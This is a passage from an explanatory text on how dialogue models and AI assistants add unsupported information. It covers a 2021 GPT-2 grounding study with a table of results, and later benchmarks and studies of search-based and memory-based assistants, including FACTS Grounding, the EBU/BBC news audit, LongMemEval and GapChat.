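Santhanam, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021), in *Rome was built in 1776*, measured this last fault separately from failures of retrieval. They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 on Wizard of Wikipedia, then gave each model either the sentence the human writer had used or a passage retrieved from all of Wikipedia. They took replies to 100 conversations in each condition. Crowdworkers first removed replies that were unsuitable or contained nothing to check, such as opinions, then marked any reply that added information found in neither the supplied text nor the conversation.

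The table gives the percentage of replies with such additions when the models used nucleus sampling.

| Text supplied | Small | Medium | Large | Extra large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence the human used | 19.0 | 11.6 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| A retrieved passage | 43.2 | 30.2 | 24.4 | 27.0 |

Larger models kept to the text much better when they were given the right sentence. Even the largest model, however, added something that was not in the text in more than a quarter of its replies when it was given a retrieved passage, probably because the passage often did not fit the conversation. Across all the decoding methods, the share of replies with such additions ranged from 3.2 to 22.2 per cent with the right sentence and from 18.2 to 43.2 per cent with a retrieved passage.

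The exact figures are uncertain. Each group had an average of 52 replies left, so 3.2 per cent is about two replies. The crowdworkers agreed only slightly more than chance, at 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the additions were probably true, since Santhanam and colleagues checked replies only against the supplied text. But the gap between the two rows appears with every model size and decoding method, which is good evidence that much of the remaining problem came from retrieving the wrong text.

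### Assistants that search and remember

Web search and long-term memory are now ordinary features of AI assistants. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, launched in December 2024, tests how faithfully a model keeps to a document. The model receives up to 32,000 tokens of text and a request that it must answer from that text alone. AI judges first reject answers that don't properly address the request, since a model could otherwise avoid errors by writing almost nothing. They then check whether the document supports every claim. The best model at launch, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6 per cent. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so this score is a baseline and doesn't measure current performance.

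Live search is harder, because the assistant also has to find its sources and cite them correctly. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters check about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading citations, affected 31 per cent, and major inaccuracies, including outdated information, affected 20 per cent. An answer can therefore be right even though the page it cites does not support it. The broadcasters have an interest in how assistants use their work, and the companies have updated all four assistants since the study.

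*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests memory with 500 questions about long chat histories. Some are about details that the user later changed, and others are about things the user never mentioned, to which the assistant should reply that it doesn't know. Commercial assistants were about 30 per cent less accurate when they had to remember information over many conversations. This test measures wrong answers directly, whereas the BlenderBot 2 experiments mostly counted how often the chatbot referred to past conversations.

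Researchers still use Multi-Session Chat as well. *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations* (2026) tests a memory method on it and on two newer datasets. In one of these, GapChat, conversations are minutes to years apart and the speakers' lives change in between, so a chatbot has to judge whether what it remembers is still true. A note that the user has an exam tomorrow, for example, is out of date within two days.
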